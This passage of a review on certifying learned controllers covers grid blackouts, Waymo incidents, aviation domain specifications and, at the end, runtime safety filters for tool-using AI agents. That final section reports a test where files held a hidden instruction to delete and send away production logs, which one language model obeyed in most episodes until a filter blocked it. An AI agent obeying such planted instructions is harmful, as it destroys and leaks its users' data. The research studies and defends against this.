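Rahaman and colleagues simulated a car and two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor, using ten test environments that differed increasingly from the original. The car planned around regions that were supposed to contain the obstacles' true paths at least 90% of the time. The regions could fall short of that rate even when the car avoided a collision.

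When the car made one plan and followed it to the end, regions calibrated only on the original environment led to frequent collisions. Synthetic data matched to the new conditions did not prevent every collision. Adding a margin for the remaining mismatch kept coverage at the 90% target and safety nearly perfect in all ten environments, including five left out of the data generator's training.

When the car instead made a new plan at every step, it had fewer collisions even where the regions no longer met their coverage target, because feedback corrected many of the prediction errors before they caused harm. Collision counts alone could therefore have hidden the error in the stated probability, and a researcher who measured only coverage would have overestimated the danger. Safety and the stated probability can also fail together, as in the N-1 study, where the stated probability was the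 violation rate itself.

The method might be too slow to give a real vehicle its new plan in time. Generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples and planning took up to half a second per step, whereas the simulated car moved in steps of an eighth of a second.

Four of the five unseen environments lay between environments used in training, and the car identified all five from the obstacles' average sideways speed. A vehicle that brakes hard while driving straight would not change that average, so the method would not detect the change in conditions.

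### Shifts that nobody simulated

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) certify learned controllers for industrial processes under a "deployment contract", which specifies the distribution of operating conditions, the highest acceptable failure probability, the confidence level and a fallback controller. For a simulated paper mill, they varied sensor noise, control delay and drift within fixed ranges.

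In simulations of the mill and a standard chemical-plant benchmark, 4.4% of the controllers Jang and colleagues approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. They call their guarantees "contract-relative". Their contract mixes 70% normal conditions with 30% stressed ones, so the guarantee may not hold if stress becomes more common. It also doesn't cover changes the contract leaves out, such as a sensor connected to the wrong machine.

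The other experiments also varied only quantities whose effects the simulator already modeled, such as load, payload or the speed of an obstacle. More runs reduce the statistical error for those changes but cannot show the effects of variables the simulator omits. Wang and colleagues warn that certificates trained in simulation can become less reliable on physical systems, where those variables do have effects.

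Simulation can still reveal unexpected problems when it runs the controller's actual code. The payload tests exposed a numerical problem that the robot arm's stability proof did not cover. But a grid simulator that doesn't model ice on power lines will never show a line failing under the weight of ice, however many operating points engineers test.

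## Failures of deployed systems outside the conditions they were designed for

Deployed systems sometimes meet conditions that nobody thought to simulate. If the result is serious enough, investigators work out what the designers omitted. Their findings are good evidence of how systems leave their domains but a poor guide to how often, because nobody investigates departures that do no harm. We can usually only guess whether a formal proof would have prevented a particular failure.

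The two grid failures below involved conventional equipment, including protective relays, fixed control rules and manually switched devices. The other two cases involve Waymo's driverless cars, which rely on learned components.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first due to overvoltage. Solar and wind output that morning were normal for the season, according to Power Magazine's summary of the report, *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A domain defined by solar and wind output would therefore have included that morning's conditions.

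Voltage on a transmission grid depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise it.

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of oscillation. Operators in Spain and France damped them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also reduced the load on lines and raised voltages. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kV, the top of the normal range. Voltages then began to rise again as large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW.

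At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage protection and disconnected 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 MW across several provinces. Each loss removed plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants tripped. The last link to France opened 27 seconds after the transformer tripped.

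### Voltage limits with almost no margin

Connection rules set the range of voltages that a power plant had to withstand without disconnecting. That range should have included every voltage that could occur under the grid procedures, plus a margin.

| Voltage on the 400 kV grid | What it meant in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| 390–420 kV | Normal range under Spain's grid procedures |
| 420 kV | Upper limit in Portugal, and the most that standard equipment for this voltage level can withstand indefinitely |
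| 435 kV | Highest voltage that Spain's procedures allowed "occasionally" |
| 435 or 440 kV | Voltage up to which a plant had to stay connected, depending on when it entered service |

A plant could therefore obey the rules and still disconnect as soon as the voltage passed the grid's permitted maximum. Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, notes in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that the rules also never defined "occasionally", so nobody could say how often or for how long 435 kV was acceptable.

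The actual margin was even smaller at some plants, where the panel found overvoltage trip settings below the required limits. Some plants also tripped with no delay, so even a brief spike could disconnect them. Under European rules, older plants had three months to tell the grid operator what voltages they could withstand. The CNMC found no record that they had done so, and nobody had verified their capabilities.

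In the terms used for learned controllers, the plants' domain was too small to cover the voltages that could be expected. A secure region calculated from the written rules would have had the wrong boundary, and a proof based on that region would have had the same error. An engineer could have found the error only by checking the plants' actual settings.

T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants tripped in the later stages, so it is less clear how much of the cascade came from wrong settings.

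### Voltage control that did not respond

The blackout also involved a missing variable: how much more reactive power the grid could absorb if the voltage rose. A controller certified for every voltage from 390 to 420 kV could have been inside its domain at 12:32, even though the grid, like the town with too little energy in its battery, lacked the reserves it would soon need.

Most of the expected reserves failed to respond. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar if its output fell to 50 MW. When renewable plants cut their output that day, they absorbed less reactive power, which made the voltage rise faster.

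Conventional generators were supposed to adjust their reactive power to the voltage. The rules required them to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, which several large generators failed to do. The rules did not specify how quickly generators had to react, and set no financial penalty for missing the target.

The grid also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and had no time to reconnect them by hand. In the panel's simulations, larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the stored energy of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

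The emergency plans were also designed for a different kind of failure. Automatic load shedding disconnects customers when a shortage of generation makes the frequency drop. It worked as designed in both countries, but it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Disconnecting customers also removes the reactive power they absorb, which can make an overvoltage worse.

Many of these rules were written for a grid of large conventional plants, where, according to the CNMC, voltages stayed within predictable ranges. The voltage control procedure in force on the day of the blackout was from 2000. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, had proposed a revision in 2021, and the regulator approved one in June 2025, less than two months after the blackout. Between 2000 and the blackout, the set of plausible grid states had grown. Solar and wind plants that can change their output within seconds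 had spread, and in March 2025 one of the electricity markets had moved to 15-minute trading, which gave plants more occasions to do so.

### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica (2026) calls 28 April "a normal spring day", says its scheduling was correct and followed the rules, and describes the collapse as unforeseeable. Its operations chief, Concepción Sánchez, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had met all its obligations and that the grid had no shortage of inertia or damping (Europa Press, *Red Eléctrica dice que cumplió sus obligaciones el día del apagón*, 2026). The company's incident report (Red Eléctrica, 2025) recommended a review of overvoltage settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections", which puts much of the blame on the plants.

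The power companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for the blackout. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the president of their association, Aelec, said the operator ran the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, meaning conventional plants that rotate in step with the grid. She also accused it of failing to correct a weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings. A witness told the inquiry of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, that disconnections of plants and customers had risen 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023, and pointed to overvoltage trips on 22 April, six days before the blackout.

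The panel's findings support part of each account. Red Eléctrica is right that some plants disconnected too early and some conventional generators provided too little voltage control. But it relied on reactors that people had to switch by hand, and the word "unforeseeable" is hard to accept given the earlier overvoltage trips. The operator is probably right about inertia, but that does not rebut Aelec's argument, because synchronous plants also help control voltage.

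The panel did not assign liability. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led it, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists staff of Red Eléctrica and the regulator, CNMC, among the panel's members. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the CNMC opened proceedings in April 2026 over Red Eléctrica's role and 19 more over power plants. The CNMC (2026) stressed that the cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies concerned, because it had many causes.

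El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 the regulator had calculated its first fines, for minor infringements. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that it expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last.

### Changes to the Spanish grid

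The procedure the CNMC approved in June 2025 lets renewable plants volunteer to follow voltage instructions in real time. Red Eléctrica has since limited how abruptly many plants may change their output, and the government has approved new voltage-control equipment. The panel also recommended that Spain keep strictly to the 380 to 420 kV range used elsewhere in Europe, switch its reactors automatically and check plants' protection settings.

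The definition of the domain should include the voltage's rate of change as well as the voltage itself, because narrowing the voltage range is not enough. In September 2025 the grid operator Red Eléctrica warned the regulator of new, rapid voltage swings. The voltages were within the permitted range, but the operator feared the swings could still disconnect many plants at once.

The plan for restarting the grid had weaknesses too. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the CNMC judged the recovery swift and effective but found that nobody had ever tested the whole process. Some power stations in the plan were unavailable when operators needed them, so others had to replace them. A fallback for a learned controller needs the same scrutiny, because it has to work in conditions that the main system could not handle.

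### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

The Iberian grid failed partly because its rules were out of date. In the American Southwest, operators were working from studies that did not match the grid around them. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012), describes an 11-minute disturbance that left about 2.7 million customers without power in Arizona, Southern California and Mexico's Baja California. (FERC is the US federal energy regulator.)

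The 2011 Pacific Southwest blackout began when a single 500 kV line tripped during maintenance work. According to *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations* (Mirheydar, 2012), the line's power moved onto the underlying network, where voltages dropped and equipment overloaded. More lines and generators then tripped. The grid was therefore not N-1 secure (able to withstand the loss of any single component) when the line failed.

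The operators' studies left out much of what they needed to know. Among the failures that Troutman Energy Report (2012) lists from the inquiry are:

- next-day study models in which nobody had updated the neighboring networks
- little real-time information about conditions outside each operator's own area
- too little attention to equipment below 100 kV, although it could affect the whole system
- operating limits that were missing or invalid
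- automatic protection schemes that nobody had studied or coordinated.

Most of these failures come from missing variables. In the three-bus triangle, one missing variable can make an insecure state look secure. Suppose the operator knows that generator 1 produces 60 MW, but relies on an old study that puts the neighbor's generator at 30 MW and the load at 90 MW. From these outdated figures, the operator correctly calculates a total of 90 MW, which is within the N-1 limit of 100 MW. If the neighbor now produces 60 MW, the true total is 120 MW, and losing line 1–3 overloads line 2–3 by 20 MW.

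The operators needed current data from their neighbors and a model that included the lower-voltage equipment. More accurate software would not have fixed the problem. A learned controller given the same outdated data would have received a plausible input inside its domain, so a check for unusual inputs would not have flagged it.

The inquiry made 27 recommendations. They included better planning for events outside an operator's own network, which amounts to adding missing variables to the input domain. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* reports that NERC's president then raised eight broader concerns with WECC, the body responsible for reliability in the western grid.

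### Learned controllers in operation

Neither blackout is direct evidence of how a learned controller would behave on a live grid. Venzke and colleagues, Giraud and colleagues, and Wolgast and Nieße all ran their trained networks on model grids, so their studies provide no evidence of how widely grid operators already use such controllers, or with what results. Driverless cars have a longer public record, and their failures have drawn responses from the manufacturer and regulators.

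### San Francisco without traffic lights

In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but could ask for confirmation before proceeding. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

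The missing variable was the number of cars that needed help at the same time. Suppose Waymo's staff could answer 10 requests a minute. They would keep up with 9 a minute, but at 12 the backlog would grow by 2 a minute, and after half an hour a new request would wait six minutes. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this, even if the test were repeated thousands of times on separate days. Sampling loads independently has the same flaw, because it misses the days when they all rise together.

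Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. By this account, the precaution became less suitable as the fleet grew, even though each car still handled a dark signal as its designers intended. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company, which reports how many signals its cars crossed but not how many requests were delayed, so outsiders cannot calculate from its account how often the procedure failed.

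Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively, and it said it would also improve its emergency procedures. The outage information adds a missing variable to the cars' inputs. It also shifts some decisions from people to the cars, so the change's safety depends on how well the cars assess a dark intersection without human help.

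### Construction closures on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

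A closure changes which parts of the road a car may use, much as a line outage changes which paths power can take. We cannot tell from the DMV's reasons, as Technopolis News reports them, whether Waymo had designed for closures of this type. If it had, and the cars failed to recognize one, they failed inside their domain; if it had not, the domain was too small.

In either case, Waymo had reason to expect more closures. The DMV had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents on 18 May 2026, and the company had taken corrective steps. The cars entered construction zones again, so those steps did not solve the problem, though they may have reduced it.

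Waymo complied and voluntarily stopped freeway rides elsewhere too. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In its account of the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had cited more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety, but gave no crash figures.

Waymo's claim and the DMV's finding can both be right. An average over more than 100 million miles is weak evidence of how the cars perform in a rare condition, just as the controller in the town could have a 1% failure rate overall and still fail on every day of high demand. A count of injury crashes also leaves out a car that drives into a closure and narrowly misses a worker. Waymo's overall record matters, but the DMV had to judge how the cars would behave at future closures.

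The response was to make the permitted domain smaller. Waymo's cars still run on city streets, but the company has to keep them off the freeway until it shows that it has fixed the problem. This restriction changes what the system does, unlike the narrower load ranges that Giraud and colleagues certified.

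## How domains are written down for vehicles, aircraft and AI agents

California could narrow the domain of Waymo's cars with one word, "freeway", because a car can check on a map whether it is on one. Few of the conditions that affect a learned controller are as easy to state. Engineers try to state them in standards, guidance and specifications, which are evidence of how much of a domain people can write down in practice.

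### Two definitions

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in its standard J3016 as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is designed to work. These can include limits on weather, location, time of day, road type and traffic. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes this definition as loose and notes that any ODD only approximates real conditions.

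An ODD of this kind describes the conditions in which a manufacturer intends its cars to drive. The manufacturer can include night driving in rain without having proved anything about how its cars perform there, so an ODD is not automatically a certified domain. Writing it down still helps, because other people can then compare it with the conditions the cars encounter.

In its concept paper on machine learning applications, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both an operational domain (OD) for the whole AI-based system and an ODD for its "AI/ML constituent", the part that contains the learned model. The ODD refines the OD. Aircraft makers already record operating conditions for a whole system, but not in enough detail to decide which data to collect for training or what to monitor in flight.

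The town from the earlier examples shows why two domains are useful. It can serve up to 130 MW of demand with both circuits working and up to 105 MW with one circuit out, and its OD should include all of this. Its learned controller is certified only for 60 to 100 MW with both circuits working, so the controller's ODD should contain no more than that. Another component, such as a conventional solver, has to handle the rest of the OD. If the town wrote down only one domain, people might not notice that it needed this other component.

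### Guidance that is not yet law

None of this is binding yet. EASA published the current issue of its concept paper, Issue 02, in March 2024. It describes the paper as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but can refer to it in individual certification projects. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent.

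EASA is developing the formal rules separately. According to its summary for a conference of aviation authorities (2026), the agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. A planned second proposal would apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

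EASA's guidance says test data should cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but it does not set a number for either. Applicants must propose and defend their own method, which has proved hard in published attempts.

### Parameters, relations and kinds of data

Car engineers often describe an ODD through driving scenarios. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, start from data instead. They list the parameters that define the domain, the allowed range of each and, where it matters, how often each value occurs. They sort the parameters into three groups:

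- environmental parameters, such as air temperature, wind or the brightness of a camera image
- operational parameters, such as altitude, speed or pitch angle
- system health parameters, such as whether a sensor or actuator has failed.

Engineers who look only at a model's inputs can easily forget the last group. In the town, that group would include the state of each circuit, which the controller's input domain left out.

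Giving each parameter its own range defines a box, but the real domain is usually smaller because the parameters constrain each other. For example, a car's smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. Christensen and colleagues call the list of parameters and ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between parameters its ontology. They consider some of these relations almost impossible to define in advance, especially those that depend on complex processes such as weather.

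Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their approach with a learned component for takeoff. The specification allows speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data from airports below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at sea level. The rest of the component therefore has to detect takeoffs below sea level and keep their inputs from reaching the model.

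They then sort the data that the component could receive in operation. Their categories, applied to the model's ODD, are as follows.

| Category | Where the point lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at zero feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, and the combination can occur | Mach 0.4 at zero feet |
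| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, but the combination cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
| Inlier | Outside the ODD, but a data error moves it inside | 20,000 feet, wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside every listed range, but an unlisted parameter makes it invalid | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

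Relations between parameters matter because separate ranges would define a box that includes the infeasible corner. Kaakai and colleagues instead draw the domain as a pentagon that excludes that corner.

Outliers can reveal a mistake in the specification. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the product is also meant for them, engineers should raise the specified speed limit to about Mach 0.5 and collect more data. Kaakai and colleagues expect some such errors to be found only in service, so someone has to record and review outliers.

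Novelty is the same problem as a missing variable. The takeoff domain lists only speed and altitude. In warmer air, the same speed and altitude call for a different response, but the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Adding air temperature to the list solves this, but somebody has to realize that temperature matters.

### One row of a specification

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) write these domains as tables. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for experimental neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, the same kind that Julian and Kochenderfer verified. For the network that gives vertical advice, the entry for the aircraft's own climb rate looks like this:

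| Parameter | Range | Expected distribution | Reason and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | Normal | Aircraft mostly fly at stable rates and rarely at extreme ones (expert knowledge) |

The last column matters most to a reviewer, who can't dispute a range without knowing the reason for it. Stefani and colleagues take the expected distribution, in order of preference, from real flights, representative simulations, a physical argument or experts. If none is available, they mark the parameter as undefined. They had no suitable flight data for their demonstration, so they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

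They then check whether a dataset matches the specification. They divide each range into bins and compare the share of cases P expected in each bin with the share Q in the data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over all bins of P × log(P/Q).

D is zero if the two distributions match. If experts expect half of all cases in each of two bins but the data put 90% in one and 10% in the other, D is about 0.51. Stefani and colleagues propose treating values below 0.15 as good and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. They chose these thresholds themselves because EASA has set none.

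The tested simulations contained 1.97 million rows, and much of the data failed. Vertical rate values spanned 88% of their range but fell in only 64% of the bins, and D was 1.55. Altitude differences between the aircraft fell in about 90% of their bins, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, so D was 1.04. A dataset can therefore include values from nearly every part of a range and still contain very little data from most of it.

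A high D does not show which distribution is wrong. If real close encounters cluster around small altitude differences, the engineers should correct the expected distribution instead of collecting more data. They would need records of real encounters to decide.

The check also treats one parameter at a time. If the specification gave each load on a grid its own range and an even distribution, independently sampled loads would easily pass, even though total demand would hardly vary. Engineers could add total demand as a parameter, but again they would have to know that it matters.

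### Ten billion cells

Completeness is the harder of EASA's two requirements because it concerns combinations of parameter values. If a domain has ten parameters and engineers divide each into ten bins, the domain has 10¹⁰ (ten billion) cells. At one simulation per second, testing each cell once would take about 317 years.

Covering only pairs of values takes far fewer tests. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of bins, for a total of 4,500. One test covers 45 of these combinations, so a few hundred well-chosen tests can be enough. EASA anticipates pairwise coverage in its guidance. But pairwise tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as high demand, a tripped circuit and an empty battery.

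Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, try to keep the stricter standard of at least one test in every remaining cell. Their method merges related parameters where possible, removes combinations that are impossible or not dangerous, and then counts how many of the remaining cells the tests have reached.

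The network that gives vertical advice has five inputs: the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical rate of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively gives more than 55 million cells.

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| All combinations of the five inputs | 55,296,000 |
| After reducing the other aircraft's vertical rate and the previous advice to one bin each | 192,000 |
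| After removing combinations judged unreachable or harmless | 76,416 |
| Cells that existing simulations had reached | 2,001 |

The simulations' 1.97 million rows therefore covered only 2.6% of the final domain. Nobody had designed the simulations to cover it. The method's most useful output is a list of the uncovered cells, which engineers can use to build new tests.

The abstract highlights the reduction of about 60% in the last step, but the step before it removed 99.7% of the cells. Stefani and colleagues did not try to show that the combinations removed in that earlier step were safe. They left out the other aircraft's vertical rate because it never varied in their simulations, and the previous advice because it does not describe the positions and motion of the aircraft.

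That second omission, of the previous advice, is hard to defend in a safety argument because repeated reversals of advice brought the aircraft too close in Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis. A coverage count that ignores the previous advice cannot show whether anyone tested a reversal.

The removal of unreachable cells rests on a calculation. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are within 100 feet vertically at their closest point. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, a conflict within t seconds is possible only if the present altitude difference is at most

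100 + (3,200/60) × t feet.

With ten seconds left, the largest altitude difference that could still lead to a collision is 633 feet, so the method drops all larger differences. Stefani and colleagues correct this limit to 1,167 feet for cases where the other aircraft can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute. Reusing their smaller set of cells for ordinary traffic would therefore leave out encounters that could end in a collision.

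The method also drops encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, since these are not dangerous if both continue as they are. But the network can change what the pilot does. Suppose the pilot is 200 feet below the other aircraft and descending, 20 seconds before the closest point. If the network wrongly advises a climb and the pilot gains 200 feet in that time, the aircraft meet at the same altitude. The method removed the cell containing the test that would reveal this error. The claim that it keeps all safety-relevant combinations is therefore too strong, because whether a situation is harmless depends partly on the controller under test.

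Even a full score would not prove the network safe, since a cell counts as covered after one test, whether or not the network gave good advice. Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety. A verifier can check every point in a cell at once, as Julian and Kochenderfer did, but this still requires the right list of cells.

### Detecting that a system has left its domain

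Since no list will contain everything, a deployed system needs a way to detect that it has left its ODD. A simple monitor checks whether each listed parameter is within its range, but it accepts combinations of values that are infeasible or untested. Christensen and colleagues therefore use recorded operating points to build a domain with a more flexible shape.

They center a bell-shaped function on each recorded point. For a single parameter x and a recorded value xᵢ, it is

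aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2wᵢ²),

where the width wᵢ depends on how close the neighboring points are. They combine these values into one score,

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × …,

and count x as inside the domain if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the town has records only at 70 and 80 MW, each with a width of 5 MW. The score is about 0.85 at 75 MW and 0.14 at 90 MW, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the first and rejects the second. If engineers know of points that should be outside, the method narrows the functions until it rejects them.

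Engineers set the threshold by conformal calibration on recorded points they held back. They choose how often the monitor may reject a normal point. At a rate of 1%, the monitor would raise about 14 false alarms a day for a controller that acts once a minute. The calibration does not limit the opposite error, in which the monitor accepts a point where the controller would fail. And if a rare but legitimate condition is missing from the records, the monitor may treat it as outside the domain.

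A monitor makes the system safer only if its alarm triggers a fallback that works outside the learned controller's domain and starts in time. If the town's demand rises by 1 MW a minute and the backup solver takes five minutes to start, the monitor has to switch at 95 MW rather than 100, which makes the controller's usable domain smaller than its certified domain. If the fallback is a person, many systems may need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

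A monitor of listed parameters also cannot detect a change in anything unlisted, such as one of the town's circuits tripping. Kaakai and colleagues point out that this follows almost from the definition of novelty, because if engineers knew which feature to monitor, they would already have added it to the ODD.

Monitoring consequences as well as inputs can help. A meter on the town's remaining circuit would show the overload, whatever its cause. Kaakai and colleagues likewise suggest checking whether a model's outputs stay within an expected range, and comparing independent sensors to detect data errors. Checking consequences and outputs is worthwhile, but a consequence may become visible only after the harm has begun, and an output can be wrong while staying within its normal range.

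### Can anyone bound the inputs of an AI agent?

An AI agent built on a language model receives text, chooses a tool, such as a command to read or delete a file, reads the result and continues. It has too many possible inputs to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. Most are nonsense, but nobody can write ranges that separate the plausible ones from the rest.

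*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids the problem by describing the agent's surroundings instead of the text of its conversation. A filter between the language model and its tools tracks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has permission to write. Four such facts give only 16 combinations, so the number of abstract states is finite.

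The certificate bounds the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of tool calls. It is a probabilistic analogue of the reachable sets used for physical systems.

1. Engineers list the abstract states, the types of tool call, the unsafe states and the states that each call could lead to.
2. For each combination of state and call, they count in the agent's logs how often each next state followed.
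3. They put a margin around these frequencies to allow for limited data.
4. They work backward from the last call, assuming at each step that the agent makes the most dangerous call the filter permits and that the true probabilities are the worst ones within the margin.
5. If the resulting risk exceeds the budget, they forbid another call in some state and repeat the calculation.

The margin, measured as the sum of absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, is

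β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

Here n is the number of logged outcomes used for that state and call, k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of combinations with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. If k = 2, R = 100, δ = 5% and n = 4,000, then β is about 0.064, and the method can shift up to half of that, or 3.2 percentage points of probability, to the worst outcome. So if a call could cause harm but never did in 4,000 logged uses, the method still allows a 3.2% chance of harm each time. Over ten such calls the risk could reach 28%, so a filter that limits total risk to 5% would have to restrict them.

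If V_t(s) is the worst risk from state s with t calls left, the backward calculation is

V_t(s) = the largest value of Σ q(s′)V_{t−1}(s′),

where the maximum is over all permitted calls and all probabilities q within the margin. V is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has halted. Since the calculation already assumes the worst possible choices, the bound holds for every model behind the filter. Engineers can replace the language model without repeating it. This is unusual, because the proofs for grid networks apply to one set of weights.

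### What the experiments showed

Baheri and Wei first used a small grid world in which they knew the true probabilities. They built a filter from 12,000 logged episodes. Its certified risk was 7.2%, and its true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated this with 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified risk every time.

A test in a simulated file system was closer to real use. The logs contained 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent that never took a dangerous route. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as exact gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero and certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller still caused harm every time with the filter in place. Baheri and Wei's method blocked both dangerous routes while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call. Forbidding everything that was rare in the logs also worked,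 but ruled out 80% of them.

They then ran seven controllers with and without the filter: the scripted agent, and three small open models each run at two settings of randomness. In some episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them away. Without the filter, the rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With it, there were no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes, which supports an average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

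The largest model, run without randomness, followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 episodes that contained it. The filter stopped all of these attacks, and the model completed 55.3% of tasks with or without it. A smaller model did better with the filter because a blocked call made it ask for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, run without randomness, never completed a task but always stopped safely.

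### What the certificate takes for granted

The logs do not have to contain failures. Where there are too few records of a call, the method assumes that it could lead to any outcome on the engineers' list, so poor coverage makes the filter more restrictive rather than less safe. But the list has to be complete. If engineers forget that a "write" command can overwrite a backup, more logging will not make the proof valid. Engineers still have to specify the certified domain, but it now consists of the effects of the agent's tools rather than the agent's inputs.

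The abstract states must also contain everything that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether earlier states helped to predict the outcome of a call. They found no such effect with the full set of facts. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test found a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. They acknowledge that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate, but not that it is adequate.

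If the outcome probabilities for a given state and call can differ by up to η depending on earlier events, the bound on risk rises by as much as Tη/2 over T calls. The largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured in the file system was about 0.08. If that difference were real, it would add roughly 40 percentage points to the bound over ten calls. Chance alone could easily produce the measured difference, so it is not evidence of a problem, but the data are too noisy to show that η is small enough for the bound to be useful.

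The result also requires that the environment respond to a call in the same way whichever model makes it. A file system meets this requirement if the description of each call includes every relevant detail, such as the file's location. But a person's response to an email depends on its wording, so a more persuasive model will get different answers. The experiments avoided this problem because the language models replied with only the name of a tool and never chose what to write in a file or a message.

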